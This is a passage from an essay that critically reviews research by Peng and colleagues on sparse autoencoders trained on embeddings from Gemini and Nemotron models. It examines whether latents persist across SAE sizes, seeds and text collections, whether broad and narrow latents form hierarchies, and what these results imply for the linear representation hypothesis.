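They tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, which software can compare with those of other texts. They trained TopK SAEs on the vectors of about 90 million texts, using nine sizes that doubled from 512 to 131,072 latents. Smaller SAEs used 32 latents per text and the largest used 128.

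The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE have partners in every larger one. Two latents count as partners if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent can have only one partner in any comparison. Random directions in these spaces are almost perpendicular, so chance can't produce such matches. For three of the sizes, the shares were:

| Latents in the SAE | Partner in every larger SAE, Gemini | Partner in every larger SAE, Nemotron | Partner under another seed at the same size, Gemini |
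| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The paper's headline figure of about 70% comes from the middle row. The share is lower in the bottom row, even though those latents needed partners in only two larger SAEs instead of five. Under the theory, however, the number of persistent latents should grow, but their share need not stay constant. In Gemini, the number rises from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881. When the smaller SAEs also used 128 latents per text, most of the shares fell but remained substantial. The share for the middle Gemini SAE fell to 58.7%.

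The last column agrees with what Paulo and Belrose found. At size 32,768, almost half the latents change when only the seed changes. The number of latents with partners in both larger SAEs is nearly as high as the number with a partner in an SAE of the same size, so much of the apparent effect of size may be instability in training. At the larger sizes, common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones. In a random pair of one persistent and one non-persistent latent, the persistent one is more common 80% to 92% of the time. The recovery principle predicts this, but so would almost any account of learning, because an SAE has fewer examples from which to learn a rare latent.

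To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of size 16,384 on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had partners across collections. For principal components, the share was usually zero and never above 15%. One of the five collections contained all the others, so some pairs overlapped. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat. When the data vary about equally along two directions, any rotation of the pair fits equally well, so a small change in the data can turn both. Cluster centres would have been a harder baseline, because a dense group of similar texts has much the same centre in any sample. They did compute clusters, but used them to study how common latents are, not to test stability across collections.

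The third prediction concerns hierarchies, and unlike the other two it needs labels. The team used the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the classification of 123,495 species. For each category they picked the single latent that identified it best on one half of the data and scored it on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at one of the two largest sizes. (Continents needed help. No SAE reliably found a city's continent until the input asked which continent the city was in.)

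The predicted return of broad latents also appeared. For words that begin with "a", these are the shares of test words that activated the best "a" latent:

| Latents in the SAE | Words in "ah-" | Words in "ab-" | Words in "ap-" | Words in "as-" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, most of the words starting with "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" had moved to separate latents. With 131,072, each of those groups had a latent, and there was also one for all words starting with "a".

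This experiment does not show that broad latents return because an SAE grows. The two smaller SAEs in the table used 32 latents per text, while the largest used 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller ones 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few latents at a time, which fits their account of molecules. A return caused by size would have been the theory's most striking success, since it is hard to explain if SAEs simply divide the data more and more finely.

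They also broke down a confusing latent from the Gemini SAE of size 4,096. It responds to the word "transform", to questions about the Transformers films and to electrical transformers. A sum of 17 directions from the largest SAE reproduced about 95% of the latent's squared length. By a rough estimate, 17 directions picked in the same way from an equally large random set would reproduce about a tenth. The small SAE's latent therefore seems to be a mixture of things that the largest SAE separates. A still larger SAE might split the largest SAE's latents again, so this result doesn't show that they are atoms.

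### Stable latents without atoms

The matching tests check a consequence of the atomic theory, so they support it only to the extent that other theories predict something different. One alternative is a curved feature, such as the time-of-day circle, which an SAE covers with evenly spaced latents. With four latents, every point on the circle is within 45 degrees of one of them, which means a cosine above 0.7. Every latent in a small SAE would therefore have a match in any larger one, whatever the seed, and the direction test would give a perfect score even though the feature has no atoms.

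The matching rule is also loose because two directions that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be at right angles to each other. A latent can therefore count as persistent even if its match in an SAE of size 8,192 is at right angles to its match in one of size 131,072.

A second version of the test, which handles the circle better, compares when latents are active instead of their directions and requires a correlation of at least 0.7. If a larger SAE covered the same circle with four times as many latents, each would respond to about a quarter of the texts that its counterpart in the smaller SAE did, so their correlation would be only about 0.5 and the match would fail. At size 4,096, 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents passed this version in every larger SAE. Those latents can't be pieces of curves that larger SAEs keep dividing, but they could still be pieces of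 curves that larger SAEs don't divide further, for example because the texts cluster around the twelve months.

Peng and colleagues show that curves are compatible with atoms, but they don't test one against the other. For the 366 days of the year, written in the form "March 14", they kept only the activity of twelve month-related latents from the largest Gemini SAE. Plotting that activity alone, without the latents' directions, reproduced the geometric structure they saw in the original vectors. Eight colour latents did the same for 374 colours. So separate latents can together represent the shape. But we would see the same result if the model had one curved feature and the SAE had split it up. All of their simulations used data built from atoms. A better comparison would apply the matching tests to artificial data that contain circles and no atoms.

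The latents could also be stable because of the text rather than the model. SAEs find describable latents in untrained networks, and those might persist across sizes and collections too. Peng and colleagues did not run their tests on an untrained model.

Some of their examples do count against this explanation. A latent for Miles Davis responds to his name in English, Thai, Japanese and Russian, and the colour latents, which the team found using colour codes such as those in web pages, also respond to paintings. We have no reason to expect an untrained network to represent those inputs similarly. But the researchers selected these examples by hand from 131,072 latents, so we can't infer from them how many of the persistent latents depend on training.

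About 11,000 latents in the largest Gemini SAE, or 8%, have a correlation of at least 0.7 with a latent in the largest Nemotron SAE. With a threshold of 0.5, the number rises to about 27,000, or 21%. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may be learning parts of one universal set of atoms. The LRH could be true without a universal set, since each model could have its own. The overlap also doesn't favour atoms in the models over patterns in the text as an explanation, because both SAEs were trained on the same texts.

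### How far this separates the two hypotheses

The first two predictions help distinguish a false strong LRH from a true one with uninterpretable features. They concern the format of the features, and neither the matching rule nor the training uses human labels. If almost no latents had persisted, uninterpretability could not have explained the result, because an atom should persist whether or not people can interpret it. A defender of atoms would have had to blame the training, the sparsity or the rarity of the atoms, all of which researchers can investigate.

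Because these tests don't require naming features, they could also reveal uninterpretable linear features. Among the 2,974 persistent latents in the Gemini SAE of size 4,096, some may have no description that anyone can find. Their stability would be a reason to take them seriously, which researchers lack for an ordinary latent with a poor explanation score. Peng and colleagues did not look for them. They also extracted 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow latents using only which latents are active together, but they chose the branches they present, such as food, potatoes and hash browns, because they could interpret them. They find it remarkable that people can understand SAE latents at all, and suggest that people and models may both be under pressure to describe the world with a few concepts at a time. To measure how often people can't understand persistent latents, researchers would have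 to score all of them.

The unmatched latents are harder to use as evidence. At size 32,768, more than half of the latents have no partner in at least one larger SAE. They could be molecules, rare atoms that the SAE learned badly, accidents of the seed, or fragments of something non-linear. The theorem sets no minimum share of latents that must persist, so 30% would have been as compatible with it as 70%. The real models do fall short of the rough standard set by the simulations, where at least 94% of latents kept the same pattern of activity at a threshold of 0.8. For the real SAEs of size 4,096, the share was 60% to 66%, even at the easier threshold of 0.7. The gap could mean that the real models contain something besides atoms, or only that they have far more atoms than the largest SAE can hold.

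The tests also don't cover the part of each vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct. A model could store half of its variables as persistent atoms and the rest in something like the onion code, and the atoms would match just as well. Perfect persistence would therefore strongly support the weak LRH, even if no concept were named, but would leave the strong form open. The SAEs' encoders are also linear apart from a threshold, so they may miss atoms that are stored linearly but that no linear probe can read.

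The choice of model limits the result further. Software usually compares two embeddings by their inner product, and under the postulate this is

$$f(x)^\top f(y) = \sum_{i,j} z_i(x)\, z_j(y)\, a_i^\top a_j.$$

If the atoms are nearly perpendicular, the sum mostly measures which atoms the two texts share. Training for similarity may therefore favour output vectors that are sums of directions, much as next-word prediction does at the last layer of a language model. Training puts no such direct pressure on the inner layers of a text generator, which hold the intermediate steps most likely to lack a human name, such as Smith's loop counter. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream, the running activation passed from layer to layer in a transformer, a natural place to test the predictions next. A researcher could also remove a persistent latent there that nobody understands and measure how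 the model's output changes.
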